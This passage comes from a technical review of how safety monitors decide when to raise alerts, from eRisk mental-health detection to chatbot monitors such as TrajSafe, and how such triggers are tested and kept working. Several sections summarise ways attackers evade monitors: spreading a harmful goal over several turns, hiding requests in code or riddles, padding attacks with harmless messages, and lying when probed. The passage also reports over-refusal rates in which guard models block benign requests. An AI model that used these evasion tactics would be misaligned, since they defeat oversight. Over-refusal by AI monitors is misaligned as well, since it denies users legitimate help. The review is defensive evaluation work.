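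The second, EARLIEST, which the team adapted from time series, learns the classifier and the trigger together. One neural network summarises the posts so far, a second (the controller) decides whether to stop or wait, and a third classifies the user. The system alerts only if the controller stops and the classifier labels the user as at risk. Reinforcement learning rewards the controller when the classification is right and penalises it for delay.

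The third compares each user with everyone else. Its classifier, SS3, gives every word a value for how strongly it suggests risk, and adds up the values of all the words a user has written. The program alerts when

score > median + γ · MAD

where MAD is the median distance of users' scores from the median score. If the median is 4, the MAD is 3 and γ is 2.5, the cutoff is 11.5. It moves as people post more, which is useful because the scores are running totals and tend to grow over time. A user who writes much more than others can still build up a high score through volume alone.

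The gambling task had 164 gamblers and 2,184 other users, and the self-harm task had 152 users at risk and 1,296 others. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall. "Document vectors" are lists of numbers that summarise a text.

| Task | Classifier input and trigger | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | F-latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Letter sequences, cutoff 0.75 after 10 posts | 58.6% | 93.9% | 5% | 0.693 |
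| Gambling | Word counts, cutoff 0.7 after 10 posts | 32.6% | 95.7% | 15% | 0.468 |
| Gambling | Document vectors, cutoff 0.85 after 3 posts | 13.7% | 98.2% | 46% | 0.238 |
| Gambling | Document vectors, EARLIEST (better of two) | 8.6% | 93.3% | 74% | 0.157 |
| Self-harm | Word values, relative cutoff | 53.2% | 76.3% | 8% | 0.622 |
| Self-harm | Document vectors, cutoff 0.7 after 10 posts | 33.6% | 91.4% | 21% | 0.472 |
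| Self-harm | Document vectors, EARLIEST (better of two) | 12.9% | 93.4% | 74% | 0.226 |

A fixed cutoff with a minimum wait had the highest F-latency of all 26 entries in the gambling task, and the relative cutoff had the highest in the self-harm task. The learned policy finished below the average entry in both. On gambling, its ERDE with θ = 50 (lower is better) was 0.060, compared with 0.020 for the best entry and 0.065 for another team's program that flagged nearly everyone at the first post.

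The classifiers differed along with the triggers, so the learned trigger is only partly responsible for the weaker results. Two gambling entries used the same type of classifier with a hand-set cutoff, but F-latency was 0.468 for the one using word counts and 0.238 for the one using document vectors. That gap is larger than the one between the document-vector entry and EARLIEST. The self-harm comparison is fairer because the cutoff system and EARLIEST both used document vectors fitted to the same training users. Their classifiers still differed, though, and only the cutoff system had to wait for ten posts.

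All four EARLIEST entries made their median correct alert at the first post. The penalty for delay can hardly explain this, since its weight was at most 0.00001. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the training needs to become more stable. One of the two gambling versions produced clearly informative scores, since the ten users it ranked highest after 100 posts were all gamblers. Its controller still flagged about 79% of the harmless users. A plain cutoff on the same scores might have done much better and would have tested the learned trigger directly, but the team did not enter one.

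Another team's program for the self-harm task, described in *Early Risk Detection of Pathological Gambling, Self-Harm and Depression Using BERT* (2021), used a very strict cutoff of 0.99 so that only a post with clear signs of self-harm would trigger an alert. Its F-latency was 0.578, not far below the winner's. Lowering the cutoff to 0.98 reduced F-latency to 0.534, as the false alarm rate rose from about 12% to 16% while recall rose by only two points.

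### Putting time into the classifier

The San Luis team then added two rules that use earlier scores in *UNSL at eRisk 2022* (Loyola, Thompson and colleagues, 2022). The rule in *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023) counts how many of a user's scores have exceeded 0.7. It allows five such scores for eating disorders and ten for depression before it alerts. The count never resets, so a harmless user who posts for long enough may well set off an alert. In *Strategies to Harness the Transformers' Potential* (2023), a history rule reached an F-latency of 0.72 to 0.76 at that year's eRisk. The data and classifiers had changed since 2021, so the improvement may have little to do with the rule.

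Another approach trains the classifier to account for delay. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (Thompson, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2025) adds the number of posts read so far to the classifier's input text and, during training, penalises correct alerts that come after the 30th post. The trigger is still a cutoff of 0.7 with a minimum wait, but the score now depends on the number of posts, so the effect is similar to a cutoff that changes over time.

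They compared this classifier with the same model without the post count, on 149 users in a depression task and 150 in an eating disorder task. With a minimum wait of ten posts, F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for depression and from 0.85 to 0.90 for eating disorders. F-latency rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for depression and from 0.61 to 0.65 for eating disorders. Every other measure improved too, except one ERDE figure for depression. With so few users, a few changed verdicts could account for much of the gain, but the comparison isolates the effect of the post count better than most at these competitions because the trigger stayed the same.

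In *A Time-Aware Approach to Early Detection of Anorexia*, Thompson and Errecalde (2024) entered a time-aware classifier with a plain cutoff and a history rule at eRisk, and the time-aware classifier did not clearly beat the rule. The history rule required the current score and the ten before it to exceed 0.7. It had an F-latency of 0.49 with a standard language model as the classifier, and 0.56 after the team added 50 words related to anorexia to that model's vocabulary. The time-aware classifier also had 0.56, while another team reached 0.75. In *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025), the San Luis team again used a separate history-based policy to detect gambling disorder.

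eRisk has since moved closer to the monitoring of conversations. In the 2025 depression task, which Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, describe, programs received whole discussion threads, including other people's replies. The best entry had an F1 of 0.85 and made its median correct alert after eight threads. Another entry from the same team alerted after four and had almost the same F-latency (0.81 instead of 0.82), because its lower precision offset its greater speed. Teams used their own classifiers as well as their own triggers, so the final ranking doesn't reveal which kind of trigger was best.

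### A monitor that chooses its response

TrajSafe, the monitor that Guo and colleagues built, reads each message a user sends to a chatbot, together with the conversation so far. It then either does not intervene or writes an instruction that the chatbot takes into account in its reply. TrajSafe never receives the user's real goal and has to infer it from the text. It can take twelve actions, which fall into five families.

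| Family | Actions |
|---|---|
| Engage | Pass without comment, or have the chatbot add a caveat or safety fact |
| Probe | Ask what the request means, what the user's role or authority is, or where the conversation is heading |
| Shape | Answer in general terms, answer only in part, or explain a risk instead of how to exploit it |
| Divert | Suggest a safer goal, refer the user to a specialist, or refuse but offer related help |
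| Hard refuse | Refuse with a brief explanation |

Sending a probe and deferring an alert both delay a decision until the user has written more. Deferral relies on whatever the user writes next, whereas a probe is a request for the missing information, although a malicious user can lie in reply.

TrajSafe's decisions are not final either. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a parent wants to monitor a 16-year-old's phone. TrajSafe intervenes when the parent asks how to install hidden spyware, allows a question about ordinary parental controls, and intervenes again when the parent asks how to secretly intercept messages. It then allows two questions about monitoring with the child's knowledge. A trigger that ended the conversation at its first alert would have blocked all three legitimate requests.

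This flexibility gives the operator less control. TrajSafe is a small language model that writes its decision in words, so it has no cutoff that an operator could raise after too many complaints. The operator would have to retrain it with a different balance of rewards. Applying a cutoff to the probability that the model assigns to passing might also work, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

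### How TrajSafe learns

Training starts with examples from 50 malicious and 50 benign scenarios, which teach the model the twelve actions and the format of its instructions. Some actions would rarely occur in natural simulations, so Guo and colleagues keep every decision to pass but replace each intervention with a random one. At this stage, the model learns how to carry out each action but little about when to use it.

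Reinforcement learning on another 500 scenarios, half of them malicious, is meant to teach it that. An intervention changes the rest of the conversation, so TrajSafe, unlike Alert, can't learn from recorded data and needs simulated conversations. A second small language model, which Guo and colleagues trained to keep pursuing a harmful goal, plays the user.

At each turn of a simulated conversation, TrajSafe writes two possible decisions and the chatbot replies to both, creating two branches that continue separately, for up to five turns. Five turns would produce 32 conversations, of which training uses at most 16. The branches share the same history until they split, so the program can compare two interventions in the same situation. Training then makes decisions more likely if they led to an above-average reward for that scenario.

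The reward for a whole conversation is

R = 0.5 · (1 − h) + 0.5 · s

where h is a classifier's rating of how harmful the conversation was, from 0 to 1, and s depends on the number of interventions n in a conversation of T turns:

- For a benign user, s is 1 if TrajSafe never intervenes, and 0.3 · (T − n)/T if it does.
- For a malicious user, s is 0 if TrajSafe never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice. Every further intervention lowers s by 0.3, until it reaches 0.

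Take a malicious conversation of five turns in which TrajSafe intervenes three times and keeps the harm down to 0.1. The third intervention is one over the budget of two, so s is 0.7 and the reward is

0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.80

The table adds some other cases, also with five turns and invented values of h.

| User | Interventions | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
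| Malicious | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Malicious | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Benign | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Benign | 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

The first intervention on a benign user costs 0.38 and the second only another 0.03. The reward thus treats false alarms much as the false alarm rate does, by counting conversations with at least one. It also implies a cutoff. In these examples, a single intervention gains 0.90 if the user is malicious and loses 0.38 if the user is benign. By Elkan's formula, TrajSafe should intervene when the probability of malice exceeds

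0.38 / (0.38 + 0.90) ≈ 0.30

Half the training scenarios are malicious, however, so the model may greatly overestimate that probability on a service where almost nobody is.

The reward has two other weaknesses. If the chatbot would have refused a malicious request without help, the reward is 0.5 for passing and 1 for intervening, so the training encourages needless interventions. The reward also does not depend on whether a benign user received a useful answer. Intervening early raises the reward only if it makes the conversation less harmful.

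### Results on HarmAmp

Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on HarmAmp, a collection of malicious and benign scenarios in which a user needs several turns of help to reach a goal. They built the malicious scenarios from two existing sets of harmful requests, and kept only goals that require real assistance, end in something usable such as working code, and take at least three steps. The benign scenarios come from a set of harmless requests that look risky. A language model plays the user and follows a written plan. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open chatbot, gave harmful help in 9.8% of the test scenarios when the user stated the whole goal at once, and in 86.4% when the user spread it over several turns.

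The test used 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios held out from training. "Harmful" is the share of malicious conversations in which the chatbot gave harmful help, and "over-refusal" is the share of benign conversations in which it refused a request. The last two columns give the share of turns on which the monitor intervened. All figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Monitor | Harmful | Over-refusal | Malicious turns | Benign turns |
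|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4, prompts and replies | 51.5% | 31.5% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, prompts only | 29.5% | 55.5% | 76% | 23% |
| Untrained model with instructions | 54.5% | 34.2% | 80% | 94% |
| TrajSafe after the supervised stage | 40.9% | 15.1% | 70% | 23% |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% | 40% | 5% |

GPT-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, prevented the most harm of the guards, but it made the chatbot refuse something in more than half of the benign conversations. TrajSafe let through a third as much harm and led to 17 refusals, compared with 13 with no monitor. With GPT-5-mini, a better-protected chatbot, TrajSafe cut the harmful share from 14.4% to 0.8%, while GPT-oss-safeguard cut it to 6.1%.

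TrajSafe was also faster than GPT-oss-safeguard. An average turn took 9.6 seconds without a monitor, 12.9 with TrajSafe and 18.3 with GPT-oss-safeguard. TrajSafe has 3 billion parameters and GPT-oss-safeguard has 20 billion, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

TrajSafe's over-refusal rate understates how often it intervenes unnecessarily. It intervened on 5% of benign turns. With four turns per conversation and one intervention in each affected conversation, interventions could affect about a fifth of benign conversations, though Guo and colleagues don't report the figure. TrajSafe also intervened on 12.9% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test that involves no harmful intent. These interventions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only from 68.7% to 68.3%, whereas a monitor that blocked that many questions would be unusable. Most of the losses were in law and medicine,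 where TrajSafe might, for example, mistake an exam case for a real patient and advise seeing a specialist. A gentle response therefore justifies a more sensitive trigger, as a second check does in a cascade.

### Better timing or better responses?

Guo and colleagues ran the guard models in their documented standard modes and did not vary the cutoffs, so no guard in the test has the same over-refusal rate as TrajSafe. A different cutoff is unlikely to have closed the gap. If GPT-oss-safeguard had used a cutoff that flagged less, it would have refused fewer benign requests, but presumably more than 29.5% of the malicious conversations would have ended in harm. A cutoff that flagged more would have raised its over-refusal rate above 55.5%. TrajSafe did better on both measures, so only the size of its advantage at a matched over-refusal rate is unknown.

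It is much less clear that TrajSafe did better because of its trigger. When a guard model flagged a message, the chatbot received a standard warning, whereas TrajSafe wrote an instruction specific to the situation. Llama Guard 4 intervened on about as many malicious turns as TrajSafe, yet five times as many of its conversations ended in harm. GPT-oss-safeguard intervened on almost twice as many turns and still prevented less harm. TrajSafe may have picked more important turns, but the more natural explanation is that its instructions worked better than the standard warning.

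TrajSafe was better at leaving benign users alone, which does depend on deciding when to intervene. But it had an advantage here too, because unlike the guard models, it had trained on scenarios from the same sources as the malicious test cases, with plans written in the same way. A fair test of the trigger would compare TrajSafe's decisions about when to intervene with those of a guard model with a tuned cutoff, and have TrajSafe write the instruction in both cases. Guo and colleagues did not run this comparison.

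Guo and colleagues' comparison of training stages comes closest to isolating what the model learned, because the same twelve actions were available at every stage. The harmful share fell from 40.9% after the supervised stage to 20.5% with reinforcement learning on separate conversations, and to 9.8% with branching ones. Interventions also became rarer, so the model had learned something about when to act, which action to take, or both. But the supervised stage had taught it to intervene at random, so 40.9% is a weak baseline. They also give no over-refusal rate for the middle version, so part of its improvement might come from intervening more readily.

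TrajSafe also worked on scenarios from AgentHarm, a separate collection of malicious tasks, for which a different language model wrote the plans. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful share was 73.1% without a monitor, 32.7% with GPT-oss-safeguard and 15.4% with TrajSafe. This is good evidence that TrajSafe had not merely memorised its training scenarios. However, the test had no benign scenarios and, judging by the percentages, only about 52 malicious ones.

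Language models simulated the user in all these tests, and classifiers judged the harm. Guo and colleagues guarded against some of the obvious problems by using a different user model and judge in testing than in training. Real attackers might still behave quite differently, particularly once they have learned how TrajSafe responds. They may invent a respectable job when asked what they do, or start a new conversation, whereas simulated users keep following their plan.

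*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier learned monitor, a small language model trained on 2,177 conversations in which people had labelled every turn for malicious intent. If the monitor detects such intent, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the chatbot decides what to do. The other monitors in the test also added warnings, so the responses being compared are more alike here, although a guard model's warning named only a category of harm.

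Without a monitor, 83.3% of the attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded. The trained monitor reduced this to 40.7%, compared with 66.0% for the best guard model and 79.3% for the same small model before training. Training on labelled turns therefore helped a lot, even without a wide choice of responses or reinforcement learning. The benefit varied widely by attack method. The success rate fell from 62% to 14% for a method that also appears in the training data, but only from 100% to 90% for X-Teaming, in which several models plan and adapt the attack together.

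Kuo and colleagues don't report how often their monitor warns about harmless conversations. GPT-4.1's MMLU score fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with their monitor in place, but by less than one point with any of the other monitors, which suggests that theirs raises many more false alarms.

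## Testing a trigger and keeping it working in service

A fair test of a trigger changes only the trigger. The comparison of TrajSafe with the guard models did not isolate the trigger in this way. Even a trigger that passes such a test can fail in service because traffic changes, alerts alter the conversations that follow them, and people who receive too many alerts stop reading them.

### A fair test against a cutoff

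Both triggers should receive the same scores, as the four monitors did in Schirmer and colleagues' comparison. If the triggers only raise alerts, the simplest method is to run the classifier once over every test conversation, save the score after each turn, and apply each trigger to the saved scores. Kim and colleagues released their code with the forecaster and trigger as separate modules, so other researchers can replace either one.

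The test also needs three separate sets of conversations: one to train the classifier, one to fit the trigger or choose the cutoff, and one for the final comparison. A classifier is usually too confident about conversations it was trained on, and a trigger fitted to its scores on them would give too much weight to a single high score. Mishra and colleagues divided their 1,200 sessions into 720 for training, 240 for choosing the cutoff and 240 for testing, without splitting any session between sets.

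Test sessions can repeat training material even when each session is kept whole. Mishra and colleagues had used templates, so their test sessions repeated sentences from the training sessions. When they had a language model write variants of the templates and trained their network again, its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829. They also trained the original network on two kinds of attack and tested it on a third. AUROC was 1.00 when one kind was held out, but 0.45 and 0.00, worse than guessing, for the other two. A developer should therefore keep conversations from the same user, thread or template in the same set, and hold out whole kinds of harm if the monitor is meant to catch new kinds.

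The most common unfair comparison is between a tuned trigger and an untuned cutoff. In one invented example, a team tunes its new trigger but leaves the cutoff at 0.50, then tests both on 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations.

| Trigger | False alarm rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.50 | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| New trigger, tuned | 15% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Cutoff of 0.65 | 15% | 73% | 79% |
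| New trigger, looser setting | 30% | 78% | 74% |

The last two rows show that the cutoff catches more harmful conversations than the new trigger at both false alarm rates. If the team looked only at the first two rows, it would report that the new trigger halves false alarms and raises accuracy, but those gains come mostly from tuning.

A fair comparison of triggers requires, at minimum, that they have the same false alarm rate. Comparing them across a range of rates is better, since one trigger may perform better than another at 30% but worse at 1%. The range should include the rate the operator can accept, and if that rate is low, measuring performance there takes a large test set. At a rate of 0.1%, 500 harmless conversations would produce half a false alarm on average.

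The cutoff's three-point lead at the 15% rate amounts to 15 of the 500 harmful conversations. Both triggers judged the same conversations, so only the ones they disagreed on matter for the comparison. Suppose the cutoff alone caught 30 conversations and the new trigger alone caught 15. The standard error of the difference is then about √45 ≈ 6.7, and the lead is more than two standard errors. If the triggers had judged separate samples, the same lead would be about one standard error.

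Researchers can use the *bootstrap* for more complicated measures. They draw conversations at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then recalculate the result. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the result varies. They must draw whole conversations, because turns within one are not independent. If they choose the matched cutoff on the test set, they should choose it again in each new set. One version of Mishra and colleagues' network flagged 24% of harmless sessions when set to catch 90% of harmful ones, but the 95% interval ran from 1% to 61%. With 120 harmless sessions and a fixed cutoff, the interval would be roughly 17% to 32%, so most of the reported interval's width probably comes from uncertainty about where to set the cutoff.

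A trigger that holds back alerts should also be compared with a control that holds them back at random, since that would reduce false alarms too. Kim and colleagues included such a control, random deferral, but its false alarm rate was 3.5 points higher than their rule's. Varying the share of alerts held back at random would produce a curve for the control, which researchers could use to compare it with the rule at the same false alarm rate. The cutoff that Kim and colleagues tuned on the test set is a tougher comparison than random deferral.

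### When length gives the answer away

Suppose the harmful conversations in a test all have eight turns and the harmless ones all have three. A trigger that alerts at random on 10% of turns would have a recall of 57% and a false alarm rate of 27%, even though it doesn't use the text.

Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 chatbot conversations. All 750 examples of gradual escalation have three user turns, and all 1,050 other conversations have one, so counting turns separates them perfectly. The hand-built risk score that did little better than guessing on their own sessions had an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. When they compared the same 750 escalations with 132 harmless three-turn chats, the score's AUROC fell to 0.083. The score rises when the topic changes, and the harmless chats changed topic more than the escalations did.

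Every session in the CRA-Bench collection has eight user turns, to keep conversation length from confounding the results. This means CRA-Bench can't be used to measure how false alarms accumulate as conversations get longer. A developer needs conversations of equal length to check that a trigger responds to content, and conversations of natural length to measure its false alarm rate.

### Drift in traffic and in harm

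A cutoff can fail as soon as it enters service. Mishra and colleagues chose one on CoSafe, and it flagged all 120 harmless chats in a sample from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In another test, they chose a cutoff that caught 90% of harmful sessions in CRA-Bench and applied it to 750 attacks written by people. The network still generally scored these attacks above harmless conversations, with an AUROC of 0.919, but the cutoff caught only 21% of them.

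They recommend setting the cutoff on harmless chats instead. For one network, raising it from 0.476 to 0.492 reduced the share of 1,000 ShareGPT chats flagged from 100% to zero, without losing any harmful test sessions. But they chose the new cutoff on the same 1,000 chats, and the scores are so tightly bunched that a small shift in traffic could bring all the false alarms back.

Hospitals have longer experience with alert rates that drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* examined a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. These counts don't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, since the remaining patients were probably sicker.

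Drift can also be slow. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis with fixed cutoffs at two hospitals. At one hospital, alerts and false alarms rose gradually over the years, probably because patient records had come to contain more observations. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, and the conditions had not become more common. The other hospital's alert rate stayed stable. Alerts on a chatbot could rise in a similar way if its users gradually start having longer conversations.

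An operator can't tell what has changed from the number of alerts alone. The monitor in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, raises 1,090 alerts per million conversations when 100 of them are harmful. It would raise about 1,900 if harm became ten times as common, or if harm stayed as rare and the false alarm rate rose to 0.18%. Precision is 47% in the first case and 5% in the second, so the operator has to review a sample of alerts to tell them apart.

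A learned trigger can fail without any change in the number of alerts. Suppose it has learned to wait at turn 3 because most quarrels cool down by turn 5. If attacks start arriving at turn 4, the trigger may raise as many alerts as before, but many will come too late. Renault and Cornuéjols saw something similar when they retrained a classifier but not its trigger. To notice such a failure, an operator has to keep labelling recent conversations and measuring recall and timing on them.

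Some companies update the score continuously. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system at Meta that recalibrates a combined score with a learning algorithm as trends change, and sends suspicious posts to human reviewers. Such a system gets the true severity only of the posts it sends for review, so it must also send some that look harmless to detect the harmful posts it misses.

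### Outcomes that an alert hides

If a moderator steps in after an alert and the discussion stays civil, either the alert was false or the moderator prevented an attack. An operator who counts every such case as a false alarm will underestimate precision. A classifier trained on these cases will learn that tense discussions tend to end well.

*Shadow running* avoids the problem by running the trigger on live traffic and recording its alerts without anyone acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their month-long trial this way. Shadow running measures the flag rate on real traffic, but it can't show how users would react to being refused, because the trigger refuses nobody. To find out how attackers would respond, Cunningham and colleagues had testers spend about 1,700 hours trying to break the system.

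Once a trigger is live, an operator can withhold a random share of its alerts. Suppose a forum withholds 100 of 1,000 alerts, and 40 of the 100 discussions derail, compared with 270 of the 900 where moderators received the alert. The 40% rate estimates the trigger's precision. The difference between 40% and 30% estimates how much the moderators reduced derailment, though it is only about two standard errors. If the forum had counted only the discussions where moderators received the alert, it would have estimated precision at 30%.

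Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil withheld warnings in this way in *Thread With Caution* (2022). Their browser extension, ConvoWizard, tells users of ChangeMyView when a discussion they are about to join looks tense, and whether their draft reply would make it tenser. The experiment randomly disabled the tool for half of the posts whose discussions a user joined. In tense discussions, users spent 9% longer on a reply with the tool on (190 seconds instead of 174). The risk score of their drafts also tended to fall slightly as they wrote, whereas it tended to rise with the tool off.

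These results are weak evidence that the warnings changed behaviour. Only 14 users finished this phase. In calm discussions, drafting also took 7% longer with the tool on, a difference that was not statistically significant but is close to the 9%. The risk score comes from the same model that produced the warnings, so a lower score doesn't prove that a reply was kinder or that fewer attacks followed.

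Randomly withholding alerts is acceptable only where the harm is minor or the alert's value is in real doubt. Users who received no warning in Chang and colleagues' study were no worse off than everyone else on Reddit, but withholding an alert about a child being groomed, or about a user seeking help with a weapon, would mean knowingly letting a likely harm continue. Because withholding can also affect other people in a discussion, Chang and colleagues ran their study jointly with the forum's moderators and announced it publicly.

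A fixed cutoff allows a third method, regression discontinuity, which doesn't require withholding the intervention from any case that triggers it. Cases that score just above the cutoff differ little from those just below it, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the intervention. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments. Automatic deletion reduced later rule-breaking in shorter threads, while hiding comments had little effect. The method measures the effect only for cases near the cutoff, and it works with a learned trigger only if that trigger also decides by comparing one number with a limit.

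### Users who learn the rule

One ConvoWizard user reported, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." The tool is meant to be used this way, as long as the rewording makes the reply less hostile and doesn't just remove the words that raised its score. A troll could use the same feedback to write a more inflammatory comment, so Chang and colleagues admitted only people with an established history on the forum.

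Attackers have reason to study a monitor and look for ways around it. Those who tested Anthropic's earlier classifiers scattered a forbidden request across a file of computer code, or had Claude answer in riddles and code words. The classifier that read only the answer missed some of these attacks because it never saw the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both question and answer. Attackers can also evade rules that use the history of scores, for example by padding an attack with harmless messages. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanation for each alert name the signals behind it but omit the cutoffs. A developer should still test the trigger against people who know the rule, since attackers can work out much of it by trial and error.

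### The people who receive the alerts

Chang and colleagues also surveyed the 47 people who had used ConvoWizard for a month without interruptions. Of these, 62% said false alarms were a common issue, and 34% said the same of missed tension. These percentages don't show how often the tool made each error, because a user sees every needless warning but may never learn how a discussion without one ended. Still, 77% found the tool at least somewhat useful, and 54% thought it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. The participants were volunteers, however, who probably cared more about civility than most people.

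Some users lost interest in the warnings. One said the tool seemed to find tension everywhere, and another stopped paying attention because the rating of draft replies kept flipping. The tool recalculated that rating every five seconds, with only a small margin to filter out noise. Smoothing the scores might have helped even if it caught no additional attacks.

Moderators have far too many discussions to check, so they need to find the right ones. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators for *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* and let them try a prototype that ranks live discussions by risk. The prototype has no cutoff, so a moderator can start at the top and stop when time runs out. An arrow beside each score shows how it changed with the latest comment. One administrator would inspect discussions with rising scores and skip those with falling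 ones, which is a simple rule based on score history, applied by eye.

In the interviews, administrators also raised factors that the score leaves out. Three wanted to know how old a discussion was, because an inactive one is unlikely to turn into a quarrel. Another disagreed with a high score because the angry user would probably just leave, an outcome Wikipedia also wants to prevent but the model doesn't predict. Stepping in early can also backfire. One administrator had mostly stopped doing it, because editors assume that an administrator who appears in a dispute is about to punish someone. A false alarm may therefore do harm beyond wasting the moderator's time. Another administrator would trust a tool to point out heated discussions but not to decide whom to block.

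Nine people who recommended one another can't represent all moderators, but studies in other fields describe the same overload. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that security analysts cope with streams of poor alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's scores, which leaves gaps that attackers can exploit. The reviewers in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) received thousands of alerts a day and went back to inspecting the data by hand. When the alerts were uninteresting, they couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the cutoffs were badly set.

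Removing repeated alerts helps only up to a point. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would substantially reduce the number of alerts but leave precision low. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a learned filter that cut a cloud company's alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. That is still about ten a minute, so a second stage groups the remaining alerts and decides whether an engineer is needed. The system also proposed over 300 changes to the rules that produced the noise, of which engineers adopted nearly 100.

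### When reviewers set the limit

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts the limit on human review in a formula:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Five reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 2,400 minutes, enough for 200 proper reviews if each takes 12 minutes.

Suppose they work for a service with 50,000 conversations a day, of which 20 are harmful. The figures are invented.

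| Cutoff | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 186 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 384 | 400 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

Weighing misses against false alarms might lead a team to choose a cutoff of 0.90. Lowering the cutoff from 0.95 catches two more harmful conversations and adds 198 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But the team can read only 200 of the 400 alerts at 0.90. If reviewers pick 200 at random, they will find about eight harmful conversations instead of the 14 they would find at 0.95. If they start with the highest scores, they will read the same 200 alerts as at 0.95. The cutoff should therefore be 0.95, even if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

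The reviewers could try to read all 400 in six minutes each, half the time they take now. To improve on their current results, they would have to recognise more than 14 of the 16 harmful conversations. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that suggests this is optimistic. When examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

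The cost ratio still matters when deciding whether to hire more reviewers. Five more would find two more harmful conversations a day, and the operator can judge whether that is worth 40 hours of work.

If alerts averaged 200 a day, they would exceed capacity on about half of days. If conversations are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 14, so aiming for 170 would leave room for most busy days. Real traffic varies more, because events drive many people to the same topic at once.

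The operator could also adjust the cutoff automatically to keep alerts at 200, but this would hide a surge in harmful conversations. If these tripled to 60 a day, the cutoff of 0.95 would flag 42 of them and produce 228 alerts in total. The adjustment would raise the cutoff and bring the total back to 200, just when more reviewers were needed. The operator should therefore keep recording how many conversations pass the old cutoff.

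Capacity also determines which operating point matters when testing a new trigger. With 186 false alarms among 49,980 harmless conversations, the false alarm rate here is about 0.4%. A trigger that beats the cutoff at a 27% false alarm rate, as in the forum experiments, might not beat it here. The useful test is to count how many of the 20 harmful conversations appear among each trigger's 200 alerts.

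### Auditing, retuning and labelled data

If a learned trigger does find more of them, the operator still has to decide whether the gain justifies the extra upkeep.

| Task | Fixed cutoff | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Check one alert | Compare the score with the cutoff | Run the trigger again on its saved inputs; the reason may remain unclear |
| Change the number of alerts | Change one number | Enter new costs (Economy) or train further (Alert, TrajSafe) |
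| Replace the classifier | Choose a new cutoff | Fit and test the trigger again |
| Collect labelled data | Harmless conversations to set it, harmful ones to check recall | Harmless and harmful conversations with known outcomes, for fitting as well as testing |

The difference in data requirements is largest for long conversations. Schirmer and colleagues note that a single cutoff doesn't need calibration data at every conversation length, as the e-valuator does. A service with few harmful conversations of 30 turns can therefore still apply a cutoff at turn 30, although it won't know precisely how well the cutoff works there.

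The developer can make retuning easier by building in an adjustable margin. A trigger like Alert could act only when its estimated value of alerting exceeds that of waiting by this margin, and the operator could raise the margin whenever there are too many alerts. The adjusted trigger would no longer be optimal for its training objective, but the operator could fit it to 200 reviews a day without retraining.

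An operator who adopts a learned trigger can keep the old cutoff running in shadow mode, set to flag the same number of conversations. If the two used to agree on 160 of 200 alerts and now agree on 90, the traffic or one of the triggers has changed. The operator could set aside ten reviews a day for conversations that only the cutoff flagged, which over a few weeks would show whether the learned trigger is still better.
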